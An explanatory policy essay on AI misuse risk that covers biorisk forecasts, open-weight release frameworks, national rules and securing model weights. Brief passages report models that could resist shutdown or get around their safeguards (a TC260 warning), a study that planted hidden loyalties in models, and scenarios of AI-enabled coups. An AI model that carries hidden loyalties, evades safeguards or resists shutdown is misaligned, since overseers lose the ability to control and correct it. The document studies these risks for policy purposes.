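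"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the cause is misuse, an AI with the wrong goals or an accident. The experts gave this broader category a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the share of that risk due to misuse is unknown. They still put the chance above 10% for both categories when they assumed that governments and companies would take practical steps to reduce the risks.

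In this study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A computer worm that shut down factories for a month might cross the financial threshold without killing anyone. The average may therefore combine answers from experts who pictured such a worm with answers from experts who pictured a pandemic.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the combined figure would be lower. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what the experts believe rather than calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

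### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters of the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. Superforecasters have a strong record in forecasting tournaments but, in this study, had no special knowledge of the subject. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work.

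The table gives the experts' median forecasts.

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

If the annual risk stayed constant, the baseline would mean about a 3% chance of such an epidemic over a decade, and the 1.5% forecast would mean about a 14% chance. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

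The forecast in the last row is encouraging, but it assumes safeguards that include requiring leading models to stay closed and resist jailbreaking. It therefore doesn't apply if anyone can download a model a few months behind the best. In that case, preventing misuse would depend much more on screening by the companies that sell DNA.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 already matched them when FRI and SecureBio tested it in April 2025. By the experts' reasoning, the 1.5% forecast now seems to apply.

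Yet when FRI later asked another group of 77 people a similar question, their median answer was again 0.3%. The groups were different, and the new question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt the fivefold increase. People who imagine an AI beating expert virologists may picture one that can guide anyone through making a weapon, then worry less when a real model beats the experts and little else changes.

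*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar range with a simple model based on past cases and expert judgement. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. In the model, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding an expected 12,000 deaths a year. Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The model is only a partial check on the FRI forecasts because it also relies on expert judgement.

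### When forecasters could be checked

Before the results of the laboratory trial with 153 beginners were known, the later group also predicted how many participants would complete all three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares these predictions with the results.

| Group | Predicted success with the internet only | Predicted success with AI as well |
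|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because people with years of laboratory work forget how hard the basic techniques were to learn. The superforecasters were the most accurate, but they also expected AI to help much more than it did. The groups were so small that these differences could be due to chance.

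Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise their estimates, to a median of 0.7%, if a future trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and only 5% without it.

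The medians don't show how widely the respondents disagreed. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. A government might ignore a risk of 0.005% but spend billions to reduce a risk of 1%.

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult virology test, then overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. Anyone who corrects only the first mistake will probably exaggerate the present danger, while correcting only the second may leave people unprepared when better models do help beginners.

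In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. But in the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress in AI than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 2028 from superforecasters and 2030 from experts for when AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

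Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions whose answers soon became known, and their skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event. Experts know the subject better, but people who already fear a catastrophe may be more likely to spend a career studying it.

The way researchers ask a question also matters most when the probabilities are very small. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a million-fold depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. Experts are probably less easily swayed, but nobody knows by how much.

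Survey organisers can describe their own results misleadingly. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of FRI's regular panel of AI experts, notes that FRI had to reword one result. FRI had asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. It first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But the average would also be 23% if every panellist were certain that 23% of the panel would say so, and they would then be predicting a minority opinion rather than giving rapid progress a 23% probability.

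Waiting to see whether an epidemic occurs will do little to settle who is right about the risk. The chance of a decade without one is 97% if the true annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore barely favour the lower estimate, and AI would have changed so much by then that the original forecast would no longer apply.

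## Rules for deciding what to release

Developers must decide whether to publish their next model before anyone knows which of these forecasts is right. They have other options besides publishing the weights or keeping the model secret. The table lists the routes of capture each option closes and its drawbacks.

| Option | Routes it closes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | None | The developer cannot undo a mistake |
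| Full secrecy | Download, and distillation by customers | Nobody outside can use or check the model |
| Hosted service | Download | Outsiders cannot study the weights, and customers depend on one company |
| Downloads for vetted researchers | Public download, until someone leaks a copy | Access favours well-connected institutions |
| Sandbox, where researchers use the model without receiving its weights | Download | The developer must run and pay for it, and some research is impossible |
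| Staged release | None permanently | Users wait, and rivals may overtake the developer |
| Release only below a danger threshold | Download of the most dangerous models | Most of the world goes without the strongest models |

None of these options protects a withheld model from theft, a disloyal employee or seizure by a state. A hosted model can also be distilled, since customers need to see its answers. Some customers can't use a hosted service. Inc. Russia notes that if DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, companies that must keep confidential data on their own machines would need another developer's open models.

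Vetted access lets outside experts examine the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares it to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which release data only to researchers who meet security standards. But every approved group is another place the model can leak from. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 groups and 87% with 200. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked within about a week of being offered to approved researchers.

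A sandbox avoids this danger, but researchers studying how a model works internally often need its weights. A developer that chooses who gets access could also keep out its critics and competitors.

In a staged release, a developer opens the model to larger and larger groups. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in a controlled setting, then offered wider access through its service, and published the weights last. The delay helps only if defenders can use the time to prepare. Software companies may patch a flaw within weeks, but developers are unlikely to hold back a model until a new vaccine is ready.

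Early users may also reveal how people misuse the model, but a short trial will probably miss rare kinds of misuse. If these users attempt a certain kind of serious attack once a year on average, a two-week trial has about a 4% chance of catching an attempt.

A capability threshold leaves most models open and restricts only the strongest. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and the developer has to test what the model can do once an attacker has removed its refusals. A model just below the threshold today may also cross it next year, when someone connects it to better tools.

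### Two frameworks applied to one model

Özcan and her co-authors, who work at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want developers to show that a release is safe before making it. They don't number their tiers or say where the thresholds should lie. They would leave setting the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure.

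Under this scheme, developers could keep publishing most models. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, while others could experiment with it in a sandbox. Developers would withhold any model they could not release safely.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI with Z.ai, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. The developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model, restricts or stages the release of a yellow-zone model, and suspends the release of a red-zone model. To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what they could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm.

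Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer cannot monitor or ban users. They also want the developer to judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do by retraining it, because most users, though unable to retrain it themselves, could download the attacker's version.

The developer of a hypothetical model called Lantern filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, and the model still knows little about the subject after determined attempts to retrain it. But with its refusals removed, Lantern completes three of ten simulated attacks on a company network, compared with one for the best other open-weight model and seven for the best closed model.

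Under Özcan and colleagues' scheme, Lantern's biology results would not prevent its release, but its hacking ability would probably exceed a threshold. Security researchers would find that ability useful, so verified researchers could download the model and others could use it in a sandbox. The public would not get the weights unless the threshold changed or the developer found a lasting safeguard.

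Under the other framework, the developer would consider that anyone could run Lantern unsupervised, that criminals could use a stripped copy, and how well hospitals and small companies could defend themselves. Lantern would probably fall into the yellow zone. The developer might let security companies use it for six weeks to find and fix flaws, then offer it as a service, and later publish the weights. The two frameworks could therefore lead to different decisions about whether to eventually let anyone, including criminals, download Lantern.

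In the second framework, Concordia AI and Z.ai say that the same model can be acceptable in a society with strong defences and too dangerous in one with weak defences. This is hard to apply to published weights, because a developer cannot restrict them to one society. A bank with a security team and a rural clinic in another country will face Lantern on the same day, even if only the bank is ready for it.

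Both frameworks leave the hardest judgement to whoever applies them. Concordia AI and Z.ai ask developers to weigh all four considerations together, so two honest developers could put Lantern in different zones. Z.ai also has a stake in these decisions, because it publishes open-weight models and the framework presents Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 as an example.

### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). DeepSeek assigns a model one of three levels in each area.

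| Level | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | DeepSeek analyses how close it comes to the company's red lines, strengthens its safeguards, considers a staged release, and gets its ethics committee's approval |
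| L3 | At least equal to the leading models | The analysis shows a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and DeepSeek documents it |

Lantern would be L1 in biology and L2 in hacking, so DeepSeek could publish it with the committee's approval. If Lantern completed seven of the ten attacks, it would be L3 in hacking, however weak it was at everything else.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assesses downloads separately from its website and API. It could therefore withhold a model's weights but still sell access to the model. It might also delay the release, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities.

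*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek must test each model without its online service's filters before publishing it. This is sensible, but an attacker could also remove the model's refusals and train it for harm, as OpenAI's researchers did to test gpt-oss. If DeepSeek doesn't do the same in its tests, it will underestimate what attackers could make the model do.

A model's level also depends on what competitors have released. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a hacking test and DeepSeek has one that scores 69, which puts it at L2. If a careless rival then publishes a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without becoming any safer. The marginal risk of releasing it has fallen, since attackers already have something better, but one reckless release could still lead everyone who uses a rule like this to release more dangerous models.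 DeepSeek says it will record each release's contribution to cumulative risk as well as its marginal risk, which could limit this effect if the company acts on what it records.

A model could also add risk without being more capable. In the British government's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was weaker at hacking than GLM-5.2, so it would have counted as L1 in that area if DeepSeek had released it just after GLM-5.2. But a simulated attack cost about a fortieth as much with V4-Pro. A criminal who wants to attack thousands of small companies may care more about price than having the best model.

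Outsiders will find it hard to check how strictly DeepSeek follows the policy, because the company records the safety margin internally. 刘 reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams including safety, legal affairs and product. So some of the people deciding on a release will work for the part of the company that benefits from it. The committee may invite outside experts when it needs them. DeepSeek says the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement.

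The policy is still more open than DeepSeek's earlier practice. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao describe a report from unnamed sources that the company had assessed its models' risks without publishing the results. DeepSeek now promises to publish a summary of its evaluations with each model. In November 2026, Concordia AI published an independent assessment of V4-Pro that DeepSeek had commissioned.

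### What Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have done

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba introduced the latest version of its flagship Qwen without the weights, so its best model can no longer be downloaded. This may be partly a commercial decision, since people who can't download a model have to pay to use it. Alibaba still publishes the weights of smaller models, including Qwen4-35B-A3B in December.

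Tencent and Moonshot published their models' weights but tried to make the models worse at cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that Tencent removed material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing from Hy4's training data but kept defensive material.

Moonshot removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these figures. Even if they are right, the restricted model did better than its predecessor, so attackers still gained a stronger tool.

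Moonshot said it aims not to release weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Since the frontier presumably includes closed models, Moonshot could still publish any model even slightly weaker at hacking than the world's best. Filtering suits hacking less well than biology, but Xiaojian Li, founder of the security company Fangcun AI, considers removing offensive hacking material a good balance of cost and effectiveness, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026).

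These steps came as the Chinese government was proposing to restrict exports of hacking tools. But Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro only about a week after the proposal, so it must have filtered the training data before the proposal came out. It may have expected new rules. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent.

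### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of those models must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code concentrates on safeguards before release and clear information for users, because monitoring a published model is difficult.

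The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. Efficient developers can stay below this threshold, as DeepSeek did with V3.2 if Epoch AI's estimate is right. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it would have to act before the release to prevent people from downloading the model.

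Someone who modifies a downloaded model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the Commission's guidelines treat a change as significant if it used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Stripping a model's safeguards takes far less. A person planning an attack would ignore the duties anyway, but the gap also exempts hobbyists who publish stripped models under their own names.

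In the United States, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025. That summer, Özcan and her co-authors found that the federal government had voluntary guidance but no enforceable framework specifically for open-weight models. California filled part of the gap in September 2025 with a frontier AI law that requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties.

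The California law makes a careless release easier to notice, but it sets no level of danger above which a developer must withhold a model's weights. Its strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was about a fifth of that, so those duties would not have applied to it, even though it published some of the world's best open-weight models.

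China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover open and closed models, but mostly concern matters such as content and users' rights. They have mainly affected public online services in China. Few developers have published safety results voluntarily. The Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites the research company SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. The developers had published safety test results for only 3.6% of these models, or about 31.

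In September 2026, the Chinese standards committee TC260 warned for the first time that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist being shut down. It has also recommended that developers and open-source communities agree on prohibited uses and tell users about the risks.

The Chinese Ministry of Commerce went further on 16 October with a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict. Ding and Anderson report that the ban would cover AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and that "world-leading" language models could face limits on use abroad. Much depends on how officials interpret these terms, because a model like GLM-5.3 can attack a network but can also help the network's owner find weaknesses before an attacker does.

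If the final rule covers such models, it may restrict open weights more than anything in European or Californian law. But a rule that allowed downloads only inside China would probably fail, because anyone with a copy could upload it to a foreign website.

### The dispute over restricting open weights

In their July 2026 letter, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies opposed a ban on open weights, arguing that defenders need strong models too. Hugging Face had needed one when Claude's safeguards blocked its work. An open-weight model also keeps working if its developer goes bankrupt or stops serving a country.

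Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory tests of all powerful models. The case for this is that a dangerous model also puts people who don't use it at risk, such as hospital patients, who have no say in which models a developer publishes. A company with a voluntary policy like DeepSeek's may also abandon it the first time releasing a model would make the company a great deal of money.

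These positions are compatible as long as the tests only produce information, but they conflict when a model fails. The developer of a closed model can add filters, limit access to trusted customers and test it again. The developer of an open-weight model has few safeguards that would still work once the weights are public, so it may have to keep them private. The same test would therefore stop more open releases than closed ones, even if regulators treated both alike. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the open models are more dangerous, which the test should measure.

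Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if its customers could not download a rival model. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open-weight models. These interests are a reason to check the evidence behind each side's claims, but they don't make either argument wrong.

Opponents of restriction also worry that it will concentrate power. Testing costs could have this effect even if regulators never rejected a model. A $5 million test would take about 5% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, but only 0.025% of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion. Governments could reduce the burden by paying for the tests or exempting weaker models. It would be harder to prevent a government that decides who may have powerful AI from favouring its friends or keeping the technology for itself.

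Publishing weights spreads power unevenly. Concordia AI and Z.ai point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A small charity may get little from a model that a criminal organisation can afford to run on rented machines. Smaller open models are more useful to the charity, and most proposals would not restrict them.

Another objection is that development will move elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's Llama. Keeping those weights private might have slowed them for a while. But DeepSeek released R1 a little more than two years after ChatGPT appeared, and leading Chinese developers no longer needed to start from American models. An American ban on open weights would now slow them much less.

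### Whether one country's rule can work

The effect of a national rule depends on which country adopts it. On release, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best closed models, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. An attacker would lose nothing if only American developers stopped publishing, because K3.1 Pro could still be downloaded. If only Chinese developers stopped, the best new open-weight models would be nearly four months further behind the closed ones. Copies of K3.1 Pro would remain in circulation, so the benefit would appear only as closed models improved.

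An agreement between the United States and China would do more, because their companies make most of the leading models. But it would also give developers in other countries more reason to stay out of it. If American and Chinese developers withheld their best weights, a French or Emirati company that published a slightly weaker model would attract users from around the world. As with the unilateralist's curse, the result would depend on the least cautious developer able to build a dangerous model.

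Company policies face the same difficulty. Özcan and her co-authors give an example from 2025, when Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people make biological weapons. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general tests. A person blocked by Claude could at least try R1, though the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous in biology.

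A large market can influence foreign companies without an international agreement. The European code may have influenced DeepSeek's policy, since the four risks in the policy closely match those in the code and DeepSeek presumably wants European customers. However, Chinese safety frameworks list much the same risks. A company that withholds a model to comply with European law also protects people elsewhere, because it can't offer a public download that works everywhere except Europe.

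The threat of losing the European market is less effective against a developer that doesn't need European customers. A developer that gives its weights away, for example, may earn nothing from the people who download them. Regulators can make its models harder to find by ordering websites in their own country to remove them, and can require data centres to check who is renting enough machines to run a very large model. Neither measure would stop someone from downloading a smaller model from a foreign website and running it at home.

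## Securing unreleased systems and preparing defences

A developer that keeps a model private still has to stop people from stealing it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes and described a level of security to match each one. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The report drew on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

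| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Ordinary cloud security, a second proof of identity at login, records of who had access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights that stay on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people for sensitive actions, two independent layers of defence |
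| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone near the weights, eight independent layers |

RAND lists 38 methods of attack, which range from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. Strong defences against one method don't make up for weak defences against another. A developer with excellent encryption can still have its weights stolen if a researcher has left a second copy on a laptop.

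The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best state hackers. Evidence is scarce because most such attacks never become public.

Limiting how fast data can leave works because model weights are large. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could send out Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights in under 40 minutes. If the hardware let through only one megabyte a second, the theft would take 32 days, giving the developer a chance to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a developer could impose such limits without disrupting its legitimate work.

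### Where leading developers stand

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an earlier review of developers' policies, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its models against states, and judged that the company was not on track to do so. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading developers at roughly SL3, though this was one analyst's judgement, not an audit. If it is right, these companies could probably stop a ransomware gang but not a determined foreign intelligence agency.

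Anthropic has adopted some measures close to SL4. It lets only approved programs run on some systems, and it limits how fast data can leave its network, although it doesn't enforce that limit in hardware. It has also made basic mistakes. In March 2026, a badly configured publishing system revealed information about Mythos before Anthropic meant to announce it, and the company later exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. Neither mistake exposed model weights.

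Developers also keep models that they do not intend to release. Some do not refuse requests, because researchers need to see what a model can do without refusals. Others have extra training in dangerous skills, like the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI built for its worst-case test. A thief who took one of these would have a model already prepared for misuse. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore recommends that developers list all their internal models and protect the riskiest at SL4 or above. The EU's code of practice, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), also covers unreleased models, because it calls for "adequate" cybersecurity throughout a model's life. However, "adequate" could cover a wide range of protection between SL2 and SL5.

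RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements that would let developers reach it by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Developers would have to begin preparing now, because secure buildings and chips take years to design and build. They might also have to give up some ways of training models. For instance, if large transfers between secure sites had to travel on encrypted drives, training one model across several data centres might be impossible.

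Even if this schedule holds, states will have about two more years in which to attack developers that are not ready for them.

### What a small team can afford

Almost any team can reach SL1. RAND advises organisations at this level to use established cloud platforms and ready-made security products, because homemade ones are more likely to introduce weaknesses than to fix them. A team of ten could also adopt much of SL2 by keeping weights off laptops and paying an outside company to look for flaws. But SL2 does not protect against insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

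SL3 is much harder for a small team because it requires constant monitoring and specialists who have dealt with sophisticated attackers. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which would occupy more than four full-time employees, or nearly half of a ten-person team.

A small team that expects to build a dangerous model should move the work to a better-protected partner before training begins. If the team waits until tests show that the model is dangerous, copies may remain on its machines and in its backups. The partner could be a cloud company or a larger laboratory that lets the team use the weights but not download them.

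The partner might be tempted to take the model for itself. One protection is confidential computing, in which the hardware hides data even from the machine's owner. RAND's experts strongly favoured it but in 2024 did not consider it ready for everyday use. In the meantime, a contract and an outside auditor would give the team some protection.

A partner can do less to protect the team's ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some methods can leak in a brief conversation or when a visitor sees a screen. If a small team discovers a much cheaper way to build AGI, it needs to limit who knows the method as well as who can access the weights.

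### Insiders and leaders

A developer may employ a spy even if it has never caught one. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) argues that organisations systematically underestimate insider activity because the most capable insiders act covertly and may never be found.

The simplest protection is to require two people for any action that could copy, change or take control of the model. Suppose each employee with access has an independent 1% chance of being disloyal. The table shows how much requiring a second person and giving fewer people access would help.

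| People with access | Chance that at least one is disloyal | Chance that at least two are disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |

Two disloyal employees would also have to find each other without approaching anyone who would report them. RAND's experts disagreed about how far developers should cut access. Some insisted that a few dozen people at most should have it, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

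A two-person rule does little against a chief executive who can choose both people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system and begin to use it to gain power. Because AI could replace human accomplices, the rule should also cover orders to AI agents. An executive who tells agents to retrain the next model should need the same second approval as an engineer who retrains it by hand.

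Records of these orders help only if the executive can't alter them and somebody else reads them. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend tamper-proof logs as part of securing a developer's computers. They also recommend checking the training data, testing the finished model for hidden loyalties, and monitoring it in use so that someone can block harmful behaviour the tests missed. They consider all four kinds of protection significantly underdeveloped.

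Checks on training data seem especially important. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a hidden loyalty in several models. Tests of the finished models mostly missed it, but checks on the training data caught it. A government that buys a model without seeing its training data may therefore have no reliable way to tell whether the model has a hidden loyalty.

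*AI-enabled coups* recommends that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several groups. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. With several suppliers, one company's leader could not secretly control every system in the army.

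Sharing a model can conflict with the advice to limit access, because each extra copy is another that someone could steal. A developer can avoid much of this conflict by letting others use the model without giving them its weights. For example, a parliament's security committee could use the same model as the president's office while the weights stayed in one guarded data centre.

Outside supervision is still weak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. On governance and accountability, its seven reviewers gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C minus. Four of the nine companies failed. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and the grades are partly a matter of opinion. A company could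 still answer the criticism about who can halt a release by giving an independent body that power in writing.

### Government custody and joint projects

RAND expects developers to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough, because a company can only approximate a government's security clearance. A government could also take custody of the model and guard it like a nuclear secret.

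Governments lose secrets too. The US Army guarded the Manhattan Project, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came with the British team, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy. The Soviet Union still had to build an industry to produce the plutonium, whereas a spy who copied a model's weights would save his government most of the equivalent work.

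Government custody would protect the model from foreign thieves, but it would also make it easier for the country's own heads of state and military officials to capture it. *AI-enabled coups* counts these officials among the people most likely to stage a coup, so independent oversight would matter even more after a government took custody of the model.

A government can control a model without owning it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, under an export-control directive that cited national security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, presents the directive as an example of the control the US government can exert over any AI laboratory. Officials could use this power to stop a dangerous release or to keep the best models for themselves.

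A joint international project would give its members less reason to steal from one another. It could also require the approval of several governments before anyone changed or took command of the system, so that no single leader could seize it legally. But the project would need staff from every member country, and each country's intelligence service could try to recruit them.

It would also be a more attractive target. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that no existing institution could host AGI development without inviting immediate attack, because the system would threaten everyone if it were out of control and the owner's rivals if it were under control. This argument is strongest for a system that could overturn the balance of power. Rivals would have less reason to start a war over an early-stage system, but they would still have plenty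 of reason to steal it. A project that included the main rivals would also have fewer enemies.

Suppose five separate projects each have a 4% chance of having their model stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is about 18%. A single joint project might attract more attacks but have better security, so that its risk is 5%. However, the thief might then get a system that nobody else could match. With these invented figures, the joint project would be safer unless the theft of its model did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as a theft from the separate projects.

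Governments could also improve security without combining AI projects into one. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. If the government paid for the research and shared its knowledge of foreign hackers, several companies could each improve their own defences. That would avoid creating a single, especially valuable target, but it would leave more places to guard.

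### Controls on computing power

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities and report those who train very large models. Both measures work best against large training runs, which need thousands of chips for weeks or months and are hard to hide.

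Running a finished model costs far less than training one. RAND cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 but estimated that someone with stolen weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. AISI allowed at most 100 million tokens for one simulated network attack, which would cost less than $500 at that price. AISI found the open-weight models of 2026 far cheaper still.

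Suppose cloud providers investigate everyone who rents at least 1,000 chips. They would notice a group training a model on 20,000 chips, but not a thief running a stolen model on 32. They could lower the threshold to 32, but then they would have to investigate many ordinary businesses.

Controls on computing power have more effect on misuse that needs many copies of an AI running at once. If 32 chips could run 50 AI workers, a would-be dictator who wanted to replace 100,000 officials would need 64,000 chips. Export controls and customer checks could make it very hard for an outsider to get that many. These controls would not stop a head of state who already controlled a large data centre, or a criminal who needed only one successful attack.

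It is hard to tell how well the export rules have worked. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American models, and US prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling chips. But without the rules, Chinese developers might have caught up. Developers can also improve an existing model with much less computing power than it takes to train a new one, as Z.ai says it did with GLM-5.3.

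### Using the capability lag to fix software

AISI's latest estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, which gives defenders that long to prepare. But if someone steals the newest model, defenders may have no time at all, so their preparations depend partly on how well the developer guards its weights.

Defenders can start earlier if they get access to the closed model first. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted defenders models that refuse fewer security requests. Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox are good evidence that early access helps people fix real flaws, though nobody knows how many attacks those repairs prevented. Access can begin almost immediately if the developer has already vetted the defenders. Hugging Face had no such arrangement when it needed help in July.

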